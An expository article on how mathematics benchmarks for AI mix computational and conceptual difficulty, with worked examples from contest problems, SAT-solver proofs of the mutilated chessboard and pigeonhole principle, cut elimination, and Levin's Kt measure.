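# Computational and conceptual difficulty in mathematics benchmarks for AI

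## What makes a mathematics problem hard

A mathematics problem can be hard because it requires a long calculation or because it requires an idea that the solver does not have. Mathematics benchmarks for AI include both kinds of problem and count them together in a single score. Two systems with different abilities can therefore earn the same score, and a system can raise its score by calculating more reliably without getting better at finding ideas.

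The systems are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

### Benchmarks, answers and proofs

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the evaluation platform MathArena, defines a benchmark as a set of samples and a protocol for scoring a model's performance on them. In mathematics, the main choice in that protocol is how much of the solution the grader checks.

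A final-answer benchmark checks only a short answer, such as an integer. Many of its problems come from high-school contests like the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program can easily mark thousands of such answers, but it doesn't check the argument, so a model also gets the point when it reaches the correct answer by a shortcut that avoids the idea the problem's author wanted to test.

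In a proof benchmark, people or a program check the whole argument. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), experts mark each solution from 0 to 7, and a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point, as Greg Burnham explained in an essay for the research institute Epoch AI. Such grading is slow. First Proof (2026) brought thirty expert reviewers together for two days to grade what five AI systems had written on ten problems. Language models can grade faster, but not always well. MathArena's human reviewers gave Claude Opus 4.6 47.0% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, gave the same proofs 66.1%. GPT-5.4 as judge agreed with the humans. Other benchmarks avoid judges by having the solver write in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents one such benchmark, with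 68 open problems for AI systems to prove or disprove.

Most of the models in these tests are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. This lets a model carry a calculation through, check it, and drop an approach that fails. The chain's length is a poor guide to the kind of work the model is doing. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) compared six reasoning models with matched baselines by tracing the path of each model's internal state as it wrote. On competitive programming problems, after a correction for length, the path became more direct as problems got harder in the reasoning models (median correlation 0.41) but not in the baselines (−0.04). On Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle, the two groups hardly differed (0.26 and 0.24). Reasoning training may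 therefore change how a model computes as well as how long it computes, at least on some types of problem.

A model's output varies between attempts, so evaluators often pose the same problem several times and measure the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) estimated it from 24 attempts per problem in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*. A more generous measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Counting any success sometimes adds little. The top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written for AI systems, has 48 problems. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 (31%) in a single run, while all models together had solved 17 (35%) across all runs. These figures from early 2026 are long out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored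 98% on the same tier.

### Calculation, ideas and background knowledge

Computational difficulty comes from the number of steps, or the precision, needed to carry out a known method. In *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice*, the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld (2013) counts a task as a problem only if the person facing it knows no method for it. Solving 100 linear equations in 100 unknowns by hand would be miserable, since the standard elimination method takes about a third of a million multiplications, but it is not a problem in this sense for Schoenfeld because he knows how to do it. Jonas Jäder, who also writes on mathematics education, makes the same distinction between routine tasks, where the student has access to a solution method, and problems, where the student must construct one.

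A problem is conceptually difficult when solving it requires an abstraction, reformulation or method that the solver does not yet have. An abstraction here means a definition, lemma or change of viewpoint that lets the solver handle many cases at once. Execution is the work that remains after the solver has chosen a method.

A problem from the 2024 IMO has great conceptual difficulty but very little computational difficulty. Turbo the snail must cross a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the top and bottom ones hides one monster, and no column holds more than one. Each time Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the top, remembering what he has found. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. Trying the columns one by one could take 2023 attempts, but the answer is 3. On the first attempt, Turbo walks along the second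 row until he finds its monster. The rest of that column must then be safe, so he only has to go around the monster, on the left or the right, and enter the column below it. The third row has a single monster, so at most one of these detours can fail. (If the first monster is at the edge of the board, a staircase-shaped path works.) The solution takes almost no calculation, and Epoch AI says in *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* that it knows of no solution that needs only calculation or background knowledge.

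A third source of difficulty is background knowledge, meaning existing mathematics that the solver can recall or look up. It is easy to mistake for either of the others. A solver who doesn't know a theorem may have to invent it, which looks like a conceptual obstacle, or work around it case by case, which looks like a computational one, while a solver who remembers it may appear to have had an idea. For example, one of the hard problems on the 2025 USAMO requires a rule for building roads between infinitely many cities so that everyone can travel everywhere and no roads cross. One rule that works produces a Gabriel graph, which joins two points when the circle whose diameter is the segment between them contains no other point. Probably no contestant had heard of Gabriel graphs, but language models could recall them. Grok 4 Heavy used them to get further than earlier models, though its proof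 contained a step that holds only for finitely many cities. Epoch AI attributed this progress mostly to background knowledge.

A model's training data may contain a test question and its solution, a problem researchers call data contamination. To avoid this in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang (2025) tested the model on newly released IMO problems.

### What problem setters look for

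People who write contest problems have long tried to control these sources of difficulty separately. Evan Chen, who helps to mark the IMO, set out their usual aims in a blog post. Writing as vEnhance (2024), in *FrontierMath*, he names three properties of a good contest problem:

- It requires creative insight, so that standard textbook techniques do not settle it.
- It takes little implementation: once the solver has the key ideas, carrying them out is not too hard.
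- It is elementary, with a statement and a solution that do not rest on specialised knowledge.

The need for insight makes a problem conceptually difficult. The other two properties limit how much calculation and background knowledge it requires, because contestants have only pencil and paper and no library.

FrontierMath problems require insight, as olympiad problems do, but by design they may also require heavy computation and advanced theory. The benchmark assumes a solver with a Python console and a great deal of reference text. Chen notes that olympiad problems with a short answer often have one that is easy to guess but hard to prove, which is why the IMO marks proofs. When the solver can run code, a problem-setter can instead ask for a number that comes out only after someone has found the right idea and turned it into a working algorithm. Chen calls this an imperfect substitute for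 a proof, though he found the organisers ruthless in rejecting problems whose answers looked guessable from a pattern.

A wrong answer to a problem that is both conceptually and computationally difficult could come from a missing idea, a theorem the model didn't know or a bug in its code. FrontierMath therefore rates its problems for different sources of difficulty.

Burnham's essay considers difficulty from an evaluator's perspective. He wrote that all IMO problems require careful argument and a command of the advanced school curriculum, and that the easier ones require little more. Harder problems involve up to three additional factors. Abstraction means deriving general truths about the subject of the problem instead of working through formulas. Creativity means finding something new, beyond a direct application of background knowledge. Depth is the number of steps in the solution. The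 hardest problems combine all three, with many steps that each need a new abstraction.

Abstraction and creativity both belong under conceptual difficulty, but depth does not always. A solution with forty steps of routine algebra is deep but purely computational, while a five-step solution may be far harder to find if the solver has to think up a lemma for each step. The number of steps alone does not distinguish computational from conceptual difficulty. Burnham's definition of creativity also depends on the solver, because what is new to one may be background knowledge to another.

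### A worked example: the rotated parabola

Problem 9 of the 2025 AIME I can be solved by a long calculation or by a small idea. The parabola y = x² − 4 is rotated 60° counterclockwise about the origin. The original and rotated curves meet at exactly one point in the fourth quadrant, and its y-coordinate has the form (a − √b)/c, where a, b and c are positive integers and a and c are relatively prime. The contestant must find a + b + c.

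The long route starts from coordinates. A point (x, y) lies on the turned parabola exactly when turning it back by 60° lands it on the original. Turning it back gives the point ((x + √3y)/2, (y − √3x)/2). Putting these coordinates into the original equation and clearing fractions yields the equation of the turned curve:

x² + 2√3xy + 3y² + 2√3x − 2y − 16 = 0

The meeting points also satisfy y = x² − 4. Substituting that for y leaves an equation in x alone:

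3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0

This is a quartic, an equation of degree four, which is unpleasant but routine to solve by hand. Substituting x = √3·u removes the square roots and gives 27u⁴ + 18u³ − 75u² − 18u + 40 = 0. This equation has no rational solutions, but a patient search will find two quadratic factors with integer coefficients. When Epoch AI looked at this problem in 2025, all the leading models reliably solved it using the quartic.

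The short route uses symmetry. Reflecting the original parabola in the y-axis leaves it unchanged. Reflecting a figure in one line through the origin and then in another line 30° further round has the same effect as turning it by 60°. So for this parabola the turn amounts to a single reflection, in the line 30° counterclockwise from the y-axis, which is y = −√3x. Points on a mirror line stay where they are. Wherever the original parabola crosses the line, the turned one must cross it too, and substituting y = −√3x into y = x² − 4 gives

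x² + √3x − 4 = 0

The positive root is x = (√19 − √3)/2, about 1.31. Then y = (3 − √57)/2, about −2.27, and the requested sum is 3 + 57 + 2 = 62. *2025 AIME I Problem 9* (LIVE by Po-Shen Loh) gives the same answer.

The short route's quadratic is also a factor of the quartic:

3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = (x² + √3x − 4)(3x² − √3x − 10)

Multiplying out confirms the factorization. The x³ terms add to −√3 + 3√3 = 2√3, the x² terms to −10 − 3 − 12 = −25, and the x terms to −10√3 + 4√3 = −6√3. The geometry explains why the quartic splits. The two curves meet at four points. Two lie on the mirror line, and their x-coordinates are the roots of x² + √3x − 4. The reflection swaps the other two, whose x-coordinates, near 2.14 and −1.56, are the roots of 3x² − √3x − 10. Someone who finds the factors by search therefore arrives at the equation that the reflection gives directly, possibly without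 noticing the reflection.

The long route has the advantage of proving that the fourth quadrant contains only one meeting point, because it finds all four points, one in each quadrant. The short route finds two of them and relies on the problem statement to rule out another in the fourth quadrant.

A contestant who spots the symmetry needs a small conceptual step and almost no computation, while one who doesn't must do a moderately long computation. Both approaches give the answer 62, which is all a final-answer benchmark records.

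### Difficulty depends on the solver

Difficulty therefore depends on both the problem and the solver, including the solver's tools and knowledge. Tools alone can make a hard problem easy. Problem 15 of the same AIME asks how many ordered triples of positive integers a, b, c, none above 3⁶ = 729, make a³ + b³ + c³ a multiple of 3⁷. There are about 387 million candidate triples, but a short program can find the answer in a moment by going through the 531,441 pairs (a, b) and looking up how many values of c complete each one. Without code, Grok 4 got the answer right in 2 of 100 attempts.

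Some researchers measure difficulty relative to a particular model. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty for a given model as the smallest amount of written reasoning that suffices for that model to answer correctly. Unlike average length, this measure excludes reasoning written after the model could already have answered. It still does not separate computational from conceptual difficulty, because a short chain of reasoning can result from an easy calculation, a good idea or a remembered answer.

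How hard a problem is for people does not reliably predict how hard it is for an AI model. MathArena includes Kangaroo 2025, a contest for middle-school students whose problems depend on pictures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.3% on it, lower than the 78.3% it scored on text-only final-answer contests that people find much harder.

A problem that is hard for one kind of machine need not be hard for another. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) built pairs of similar-looking families of logical formulas that no assignment of true and false can satisfy. Within a pair, a conventional solving program needed up to 51 times as much search to refute one family as the other. Three language models then had to say whether each formula was satisfiable. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 did better on the family that was easy for the solver, by 20 and 17 percentage points, but Llama 4 did worse on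 it by 32. Renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses of another set of formulas, which changes nothing logically, cut Llama 3.3's accuracy from 100% to under 7%. These were not leading models, and they had to give only a verdict, so some of the pattern may reflect habits of guessing. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that a formula is equally difficult for everyone.

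Even a comparison of total effort can mislead when a problem requires both mathematical thinking and programming. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, studied a website with problems of this kind, comparing the tokens models used per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers. For 20 of 25 model configurations, token use grew more slowly than human time as problems got harder, at least on problems the models could solve fairly often. This may not mean that the models scale better at the mathematics, because the totals also include programming. In the paper's hypothetical example, a person thinks for 30 minutes and programs for two hours, while a model thinks for 45 minutes and programs for 15. The model finishes in 60 minutes rather than 150, although it takes longer on the mathematics.

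Pass rates have the same ambiguity. Hasan and colleagues model the chance of success within a short budget as q = α × ε, where α is the chance of finding a workable strategy and ε is the chance of completing it. A pass rate of 25% could come from a solver that finds a strategy one time in four and always completes it, or from one that always finds a strategy but completes it one time in four. A hint would help only the first solver, while a calculator might be all the second needs.

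## How a missing concept turns into a long calculation

A solver without the right idea can sometimes reach the answer by calculating more. On the rotated parabola problem, a solver who missed the symmetry needed a page of algebra. Other problems, without the right idea, take more steps than any computer could carry out, and for a few of them mathematicians have proved how fast the number of steps grows.

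### The chessboard without two corners

Removing two diagonally opposite corners from an 8×8 chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover them all? A program can check by laying dominoes one at a time, backing up whenever a square can no longer be covered, and continuing until it has ruled out every arrangement. The intact board has 12,988,816 complete tilings, which gives some idea of the size of the search.

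Colouring the squares alternately black and white makes the search unnecessary. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 black squares and 31 white ones. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no tiling exists. The same argument works for every board with an even side and any two missing squares of the same colour, so this one abstraction handles infinitely many cases.

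The computer scientist John McCarthy turned the puzzle into a test for theorem-proving programs. In *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, McCarthy (1964) pointed out that the impossibility is easy to state in first-order logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists", applied to individual objects), but the usual counting argument does not readily translate into it. He conjectured that the problem would be very difficult for these programs.

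Shmuel Winograd of IBM later offered a proof that he called non-creative because it did not use the colours, and his claim set off an informal contest for the least creative proof. He used only odd and even numbers. The top row has seven squares, and horizontal dominoes fill them in pairs, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. That leaves an odd number of the second row's eight squares to fill, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must also extend into the third row, and the same holds for each pair of neighbouring rows down the board. Adding these seven odd numbers gives an odd number of vertical dominoes. The same reasoning across the columns gives an odd number of horizontal ones. The total would then be even, but covering the 62 squares takes 31 dominoes.

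Marvin Minsky's entry was closer to plain calculation. Squares on the same diagonal never share an edge, so every domino links two neighbouring diagonals. The diagonal next to a missing corner has two squares, and the dominoes on them must also cover two squares of the diagonal of three. The remaining square needs a domino that extends into the diagonal of four, leaving three squares there. Continuing in this way leaves two squares on the diagonal of five, four on the diagonal of six and three on the diagonal of seven, so three dominoes extend into the long diagonal of eight. Three more extend into it from the other side, leaving two squares uncovered. This takes a minute, but a board of another size needs a new calculation.

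In *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999), McCarthy calls a solution creative if it involves concepts found neither in the problem statement nor in the general knowledge around it. By that standard, he judged the human entries creative after all. He reserved "genuinely non-creative" for proofs by programs that translate the board into true-or-false variables and search. One such program, by Mark Stickel, took 5.3 seconds on a 1990s desktop processor.

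Calculation is an adequate replacement for the idea on an ordinary board, but becomes inadequate as the board grows. Programs of this kind, known as SAT solvers, look for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula or prove that none exist. Heule, Kiesl and Biere report in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* that a 2018 solver competition included cut boards with sides from 15 to 20, and that no entrant solved the two largest within 5,000 seconds. A newer solver, Kissat, does finish the 20×20 board, but its proof has over 65 million clauses, according to *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026).

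Organising the calculation better helps even without colours. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) describes a program that scans the board column by column and tracks which sets of squares the dominoes from the previous column could occupy. The paper reports a large gain from this, whereas the calculation still grew exponentially when organised in simpler ways.

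Bryant and colleagues went further by adding the missing idea. The formula contains no colours, so they introduced new variables that count the dominoes sticking out of each column, separately for the two colours of square they start from. Because the first column lacks a corner, its two counts must differ by one. Each later column passes that difference on, which leads to a contradiction in the last column. The overall mismatch is 32 − 30 = 2, which vanishes modulo 2 but not modulo 3, so the counters only have to keep remainders on division by 3. With these counters, the proof stays under a million clauses for boards with sides of up to 140 squares. Proving a lemma once for a vertical strip of the board and reusing it raises that limit to 318, and cutting the strips into tiles raises it to 384. People, not the solver, came up with the counters and lemmas that reduced the proof from 65 million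 clauses.

A programmer can also solve the puzzle without colouring or blind search by recognising it as a matching problem. A standard algorithm then decides in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the board's size) whether dominoes can cover a given board. This approach requires background knowledge but no new idea about chessboards.

### Pigeons, holes and new definitions

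The chessboard result depends on counting. The pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons cannot occupy n holes with at most one pigeon in each, is counting in its simplest form. Logicians use the principle to measure how much weaker a proof system is when it cannot introduce new concepts.

Resolution, which underlies most SAT solvers, is the simplest system of interest. It works on clauses, lists of alternatives joined by "or" (∨). Its only rule derives A ∨ B from A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x, where ¬ means "not". A set of clauses is contradictory if repeated use of the rule produces the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy.

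Take three pigeons a, b and c and two holes, and write a1 for "pigeon a is in hole 1". Three clauses put every pigeon in a hole:

a1 ∨ a2, b1 ∨ b2, c1 ∨ c2

Six more keep any two pigeons from sharing a hole:

¬a1 ∨ ¬b1, ¬a1 ∨ ¬c1, ¬b1 ∨ ¬c1, ¬a2 ∨ ¬b2, ¬a2 ∨ ¬c2, ¬b2 ∨ ¬c2

A resolution proof can begin by ruling out hole 1 for pigeon b:

1. a1 ∨ a2 and ¬a1 ∨ ¬b1 give a2 ∨ ¬b1.
2. Adding ¬a2 ∨ ¬c2 gives ¬b1 ∨ ¬c2.
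3. Adding c1 ∨ c2 gives ¬b1 ∨ c1.
4. Adding ¬b1 ∨ ¬c1 gives ¬b1.

Pigeon b must therefore be in hole 2. Seven more steps of the same kind put both a and c in hole 1 and end in the empty clause.

The proof works by cases, and the cases multiply as pigeons are added. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that this is unavoidable, because every resolution proof of the principle has a length exponential in n. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, attribute the result to resolution's inability to count. Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, call Haken's bound "superpolynomial" and credit exponential ones to later authors. Both descriptions are right, because the formula has a length of order n³, so a bound that is exponential in the number of pigeons is superpolynomial but less than exponential in the length of the formula.

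Extended resolution adds one permission. At any point the proof may introduce a new variable as a name for a combination of old ones. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that this is enough for short proofs. His idea was to remove one pigeon and one hole by moving pigeons around. In the small case, remove pigeon c and hole 2. If a or b was in hole 2, it moves into the place that c leaves behind. Two definitions express the new arrangement:

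a′ = a1 ∨ (a2 ∧ c1), b′ = b1 ∨ (b2 ∧ c1)

Here ∧ means "and", and a′ means that pigeon a is in hole 1 after the move. Two facts follow.

- Each remaining pigeon has a place. If a was in hole 1, then a′ holds at once. Otherwise a was in hole 2, so c was not, so c was in hole 1, and a′ holds again. The same goes for b.
- They do not share it. If both a′ and b′ held, then a and b were both in hole 1, or both in hole 2, or one of them was in hole 1 together with c. The original clauses forbid all of these.

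Now two pigeons occupy one hole, which is a contradiction. The definition has the same form with n holes. Pigeon p is in hole h after the move if it was there before, or if it was in hole n while the last pigeon was in hole h. Each round reduces the problem with n holes to the same problem with n − 1, so only one hole is left after n − 1 rounds.

Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, counted the clauses exactly. They used DRAT, the standard format in which SAT solvers record proofs, where a single added clause can cover a whole chain of forced consequences. Cook's method adds

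n⁴/4 + 7n³/6 + n²/4 − 2n/3

clauses, or 26,169,100 for n = 100. A more economical way of writing the intermediate problems brought this down to 2,456,527. The solvers' own proofs, which search without Cook's definition, grew exponentially and became far longer than either construction once n exceeded 10.

Definitions also add length to a proof, and on small problems they may not save enough to make up for it. For three pigeons, Cook's formula gives 13 clauses, while a direct DRAT proof needs only two, ¬b1 and the empty clause. Grosof and colleagues found that up to n = 7, the shortest known proofs come from a solver that introduces no definitions. A benchmark of small cases could therefore fail to show the value of an idea at all.

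The same lemma can save a great deal of time inside a larger problem. Bryant and colleagues tried to colour the squares of an n×n board with n colours so that no queen's move joins two squares of the same colour. This is impossible for n = 8, 9 and 10. A queen can move between any two squares in the same row, column or long diagonal, so each of these lines must contain every colour exactly once. This follows by a pigeonhole argument, but resolution has no short proof of it. With the colours on one diagonal fixed in advance, the solver CaDiCaL took 5.7 seconds for n = 8 and 801 seconds for n = 9, and had not finished n = 10 after an hour. When it was also given the fact that every colour appears in every such line, the times fell to 0.01, 0.26 and 12.5 seconds.

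### What removing lemmas costs

A lemma lets a proof establish something once and use it many times. Logicians call the step that brings a lemma into a formal proof a cut: if the premises prove A, and A proves B, then the premises prove B. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that any proof with cuts in first-order logic can be rewritten as one without them, a process called cut elimination.

Cut-free proofs suit machines because every formula in them is built from pieces of the statement to be proved, so a program can search for such a proof without inventing new formulas. But a cut can introduce any formula, and choosing a good one may be the whole difficulty of proving a theorem.

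A program that avoids cuts may need a much longer proof. Suppose that a property d holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for x it also holds for x + 1. A cut-free proof that d holds for 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰, has to apply the second premise 1,048,576 times. A proof with lemmas can first apply that premise twice to show that whenever d holds for x it also holds for x + 2. Applying this lemma twice extends the result to x + 4. After twenty such doublings and some routine arithmetic, the proof is complete.

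The trick can be repeated with a new definition. Let E(x) mean that, for every y, if d holds for y then it holds for y + 2ˣ. The doubling argument proves that E holds for 0 and passes from x to x + 1, so E has the same two features as d. Applying the doubling argument to E then reaches E(2ᵏ) in about k steps, which gives d for 2^(2ᵏ). For k = 5 that number is more than four billion. Each further level of definition adds another exponential. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently used constructions of this general kind to prove that no fixed stack of exponentials bounds how much longer a proof can become when its cuts are eliminated. Some theorems have short proofs, but their cut-free proofs are all at least as long as a tower 2^(2^(2^…)), and the height of the tower grows from one theorem to the next.

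The increase in proof length is smaller in practical examples. Bryant and colleagues proved that certain graphs need more than a given number of colours, using a chain of lemmas in which each proof applies the previous lemma several times. For the largest graph they tested, the proof had 248,343 clauses when each lemma was proved once and reused, and 1,653,905 when its proof was repeated at every use.

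The philosopher George Boolos published an extreme case in 1987 under the title "A Curious Inference". It has five premises, which are easiest to read as statements about the positive whole numbers:

- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
- d holds for 1.
- If d holds for x, it holds for x + 1.

The conclusion is that d holds for f(5, 5), and f grows extremely fast. The premises give f(1, y) = 2y and f(2, y) = 2ʸ. The next row, f(3, y), is a tower of y twos, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. Then f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is larger still. A cut-free proof has to go from 1 to f(5, 5) one step at a time. Boolos showed that the length of such a proof is comparable to f(5, 5), so it would not fit in the universe.

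His short proof never computes the number. Call a property inductive if it holds for 1 and passes from every x to x + 1, and let N contain whatever has every inductive property. The claim is that f(x, y) is in N for every y in N. For x = 1, this follows quickly from the first two premises. Suppose the claim is true for some x. Then f(x + 1, 1) = 2 is in N. If f(x + 1, y) is in N, so is f(x, f(x + 1, y)), which equals f(x + 1, y + 1) by the third premise. The claim is therefore true for x + 1. Repeating this step four times proves the claim for x = 5, so f(5, 5) is in N. Since d is an inductive property, d holds for f(5, 5).

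The definition of N refers to all properties, which second-order logic allows but first-order logic does not. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) found that automated provers for such richer logics could not find Boolos's argument unaided. When the researchers supplied two definitions, one for "inductive" and one for "f(x, y) is in N", but none of the lemmas, three of the five provers succeeded. The fastest, E, took 13.8 seconds. With the two definitions merged into one, E needed 0.2 seconds and 53 inferences.

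Benzmüller and colleagues were surprised that the provers found all the intermediate lemmas themselves once they had the right vocabulary. The success was fragile, though, since only E, of the five provers, solved the merged version. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) still relies on a person to supply the missing definition, and describes the provers' own means of introducing cuts as far too weak in general.

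### Measuring ideas in bits

These examples compare the length of a proof with and without a concept. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that puts the concept and the calculation on the same scale. For a string of symbols x, it is

Kt(x) = min (|p| + log₂ t)

where the minimum is over all programs p that print x, |p| is the length of the program in bits, and t is the number of steps it runs. A long program that finishes quickly can have the same total as a short one that runs for ages. If x is the solution to a problem, one can loosely read |p| as the size of the idea and log₂ t as the amount of work, with one extra bit of idea worth a halving of the work.

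The logarithm comes from how a solver could search without any idea. It could run every program in parallel and give each one a share of the computing time that halves with every additional bit of length. A program of length |p| then gets about one step in every 2^|p|, so it finishes after roughly 2^|p| × t total steps. The logarithm of that number is |p| + log₂ t, so Kt is roughly the logarithm of the time this search would need.

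Suppose, with invented figures, that a program for covering puzzles takes 300 bits if it searches blindly and 330 bits if it also counts colours. Each program's total is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it runs, and a lower total is better. On a small board, the blind search takes 2²⁵ steps and the counting 2⁷, so the blind search is better, with a total of 325 against 337. On a larger board, the search takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps and the counting 2¹⁰, so counting is better, with a total of 340 against 400. The 30 extra bits lower the total once they cut the running time by a factor of more than 2³⁰, or about a billion.

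The same arithmetic determines when a solver can substitute blind trial for an idea. Finding a 20-bit idea this way takes up to 2²⁰ attempts, or about a million. If each attempt takes a second, one processor needs about twelve days and a thousand processors need under twenty minutes. A 60-bit idea takes up to 2⁶⁰ attempts, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, which would occupy a million processors for some 36,500 years. Making each attempt a thousand times faster extends the search by only about ten bits.

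Two conditions apply. First, the solver must be able to recognise the right candidate. A proof checker such as Lean makes this possible for proofs, but generating a million different integers doesn't help a contestant know which one is correct. Second, to measure the difficulty of finding an argument, the string x has to contain the argument. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 integers, so a program can print it using about ten bits of information however hard the problem is.

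Training makes a language model much more likely to try some ideas than others, so the size of an idea depends on the model. If a model finds a workable strategy in a fraction α of its attempts, the size of that strategy for the model is log₂(1/α) bits. This is the same α as in the pass-rate formula of Hasan and colleagues. A strategy that appears once in a thousand attempts is a ten-bit idea, and about a thousand attempts can substitute for having it. If training raises α to one in four, the strategy shrinks to two bits.

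### What the measure leaves open

How hard an idea is to express depends on the language in which the solver works. For instance, the pigeonhole principle is easy to prove by adding inequalities. Suppose three pigeons, a, b and c, must fit into two holes, with at most one in each. Let a1 be 1 if pigeon a is in hole 1 and 0 otherwise, and define the other variables in the same way. The rules for hole 1 are a1 + b1 ≤ 1, a1 + c1 ≤ 1 and b1 + c1 ≤ 1. Adding them and halving gives a1 + b1 + c1 ≤ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, it is at most 1. The same holds for hole 2, so at most two of the three pigeons have places. This system, called cutting planes, already includes counting in its language, so the proof does not have to construct it. Hirsch (2026) shows in a lecture in *Boolean Satisfiability* that the system has short proofs for every number of pigeons.

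Short proofs of the pigeonhole principle don't require new definitions either. *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) gives proofs of polynomial length in a Frege system, an ordinary textbook system of propositional logic with no rule for naming new variables. Haken's theorem therefore shows only that the principle is hard for resolution, and it may be trivial for a solver with a richer language.

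Changing the programming language changes program length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two languages. This matters little in theory, but a translator may take thousands of bits, far more than the difference between a 20-bit idea and a 60-bit one. Absolute values of Kt for real mathematical ideas therefore mean little, and comparisons within one language are safer.

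The solver's library of known theorems matters just as much. Someone with access to a million catalogued theorems can point to any one of them with 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Inventing the same theorem from nothing might take hundreds of bits. Background knowledge turns a large idea into a short reference. McCarthy noticed the same thing when he tried to write down the idea behind the colouring proof. He wrote that "A domino covers two squares of opposite color" was enough for some people, while others also had to be told that the two missing squares are the same colour.

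No program can compute the length of the shortest description of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose shortest description exceeds a billion bits. That program would be a description of the string far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Levin's Kt is computable because it also counts running time. We can find it by running every program up to a time limit, but this takes about as long as the blind search whose duration it measures. For research problems, then, people can only estimate how large an idea was, usually after someone has found it.

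A short program or proof may contain no concept that a person would recognise, or it may contain a different one from the concept people had in mind. Heule and colleagues found a new argument for the chessboard, which does not use colour, while reading proofs that a modified SAT solver had produced. Two horizontal dominoes stacked in a 2×2 block cover the same squares as two vertical ones. So if any tiling exists, one exists without such horizontal pairs, and the search can ignore every arrangement that contains such a pair. Excluding these pairs and one similar pattern shrinks the search so much that an ordinary solver can finish a 50×50 board. The researchers noticed the argument because the clauses that expressed it were unusually short, and they concluded that programs should be equipped to find short arguments of their own instead of simulating human thinking.

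## Making the calculation longer while the idea stays the same

An experimenter can test execution by choosing a task with a known procedure and increasing only the number of steps. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand uses the same method as multiplying two three-digit numbers, but requires many more single-digit products and carries. If a model's accuracy falls as the numbers get longer, the model may be making slips, or it may never have had the general method and have solved the short cases some other way. Most of the disagreement about these experiments is over how to distinguish these two explanations.

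### Why accuracy can collapse suddenly

Suppose a solver gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened earlier, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes two steps correctly with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. Let H be the number of steps that it completes without error half the time. Then p^H = 1/2, so

H = ln(1/2) / ln(p)

H, the number of steps at which the chance of making no error falls to 50%, is about 69 at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9%, and 6,931 at 99.99%. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point. On a problem with forty steps of routine algebra, the same improvement raises the success rate from 67% to 96%, without any new idea.

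The Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle at the centre of this debate, gets longer much faster. A stack of disks of different sizes stands on one of three pegs. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the solver moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the N − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ᴺ − 1 moves in total. The formula pⁿ gives these chances of a perfect solution:

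| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 86% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Doubling the number of moves squares the chance of success, which hardly changes a chance close to 1 but makes a small one much smaller. A graph of accuracy against the number of disks can therefore appear to show a sudden loss of ability, even though the solver is just as reliable on each move as before.

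Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument about language models in *Faith and Fate*. GPT-4 was right 59% of the time when multiplying two three-digit numbers, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Random slips do not easily explain a drop at exactly that boundary, so the trained model probably never learned the general method.

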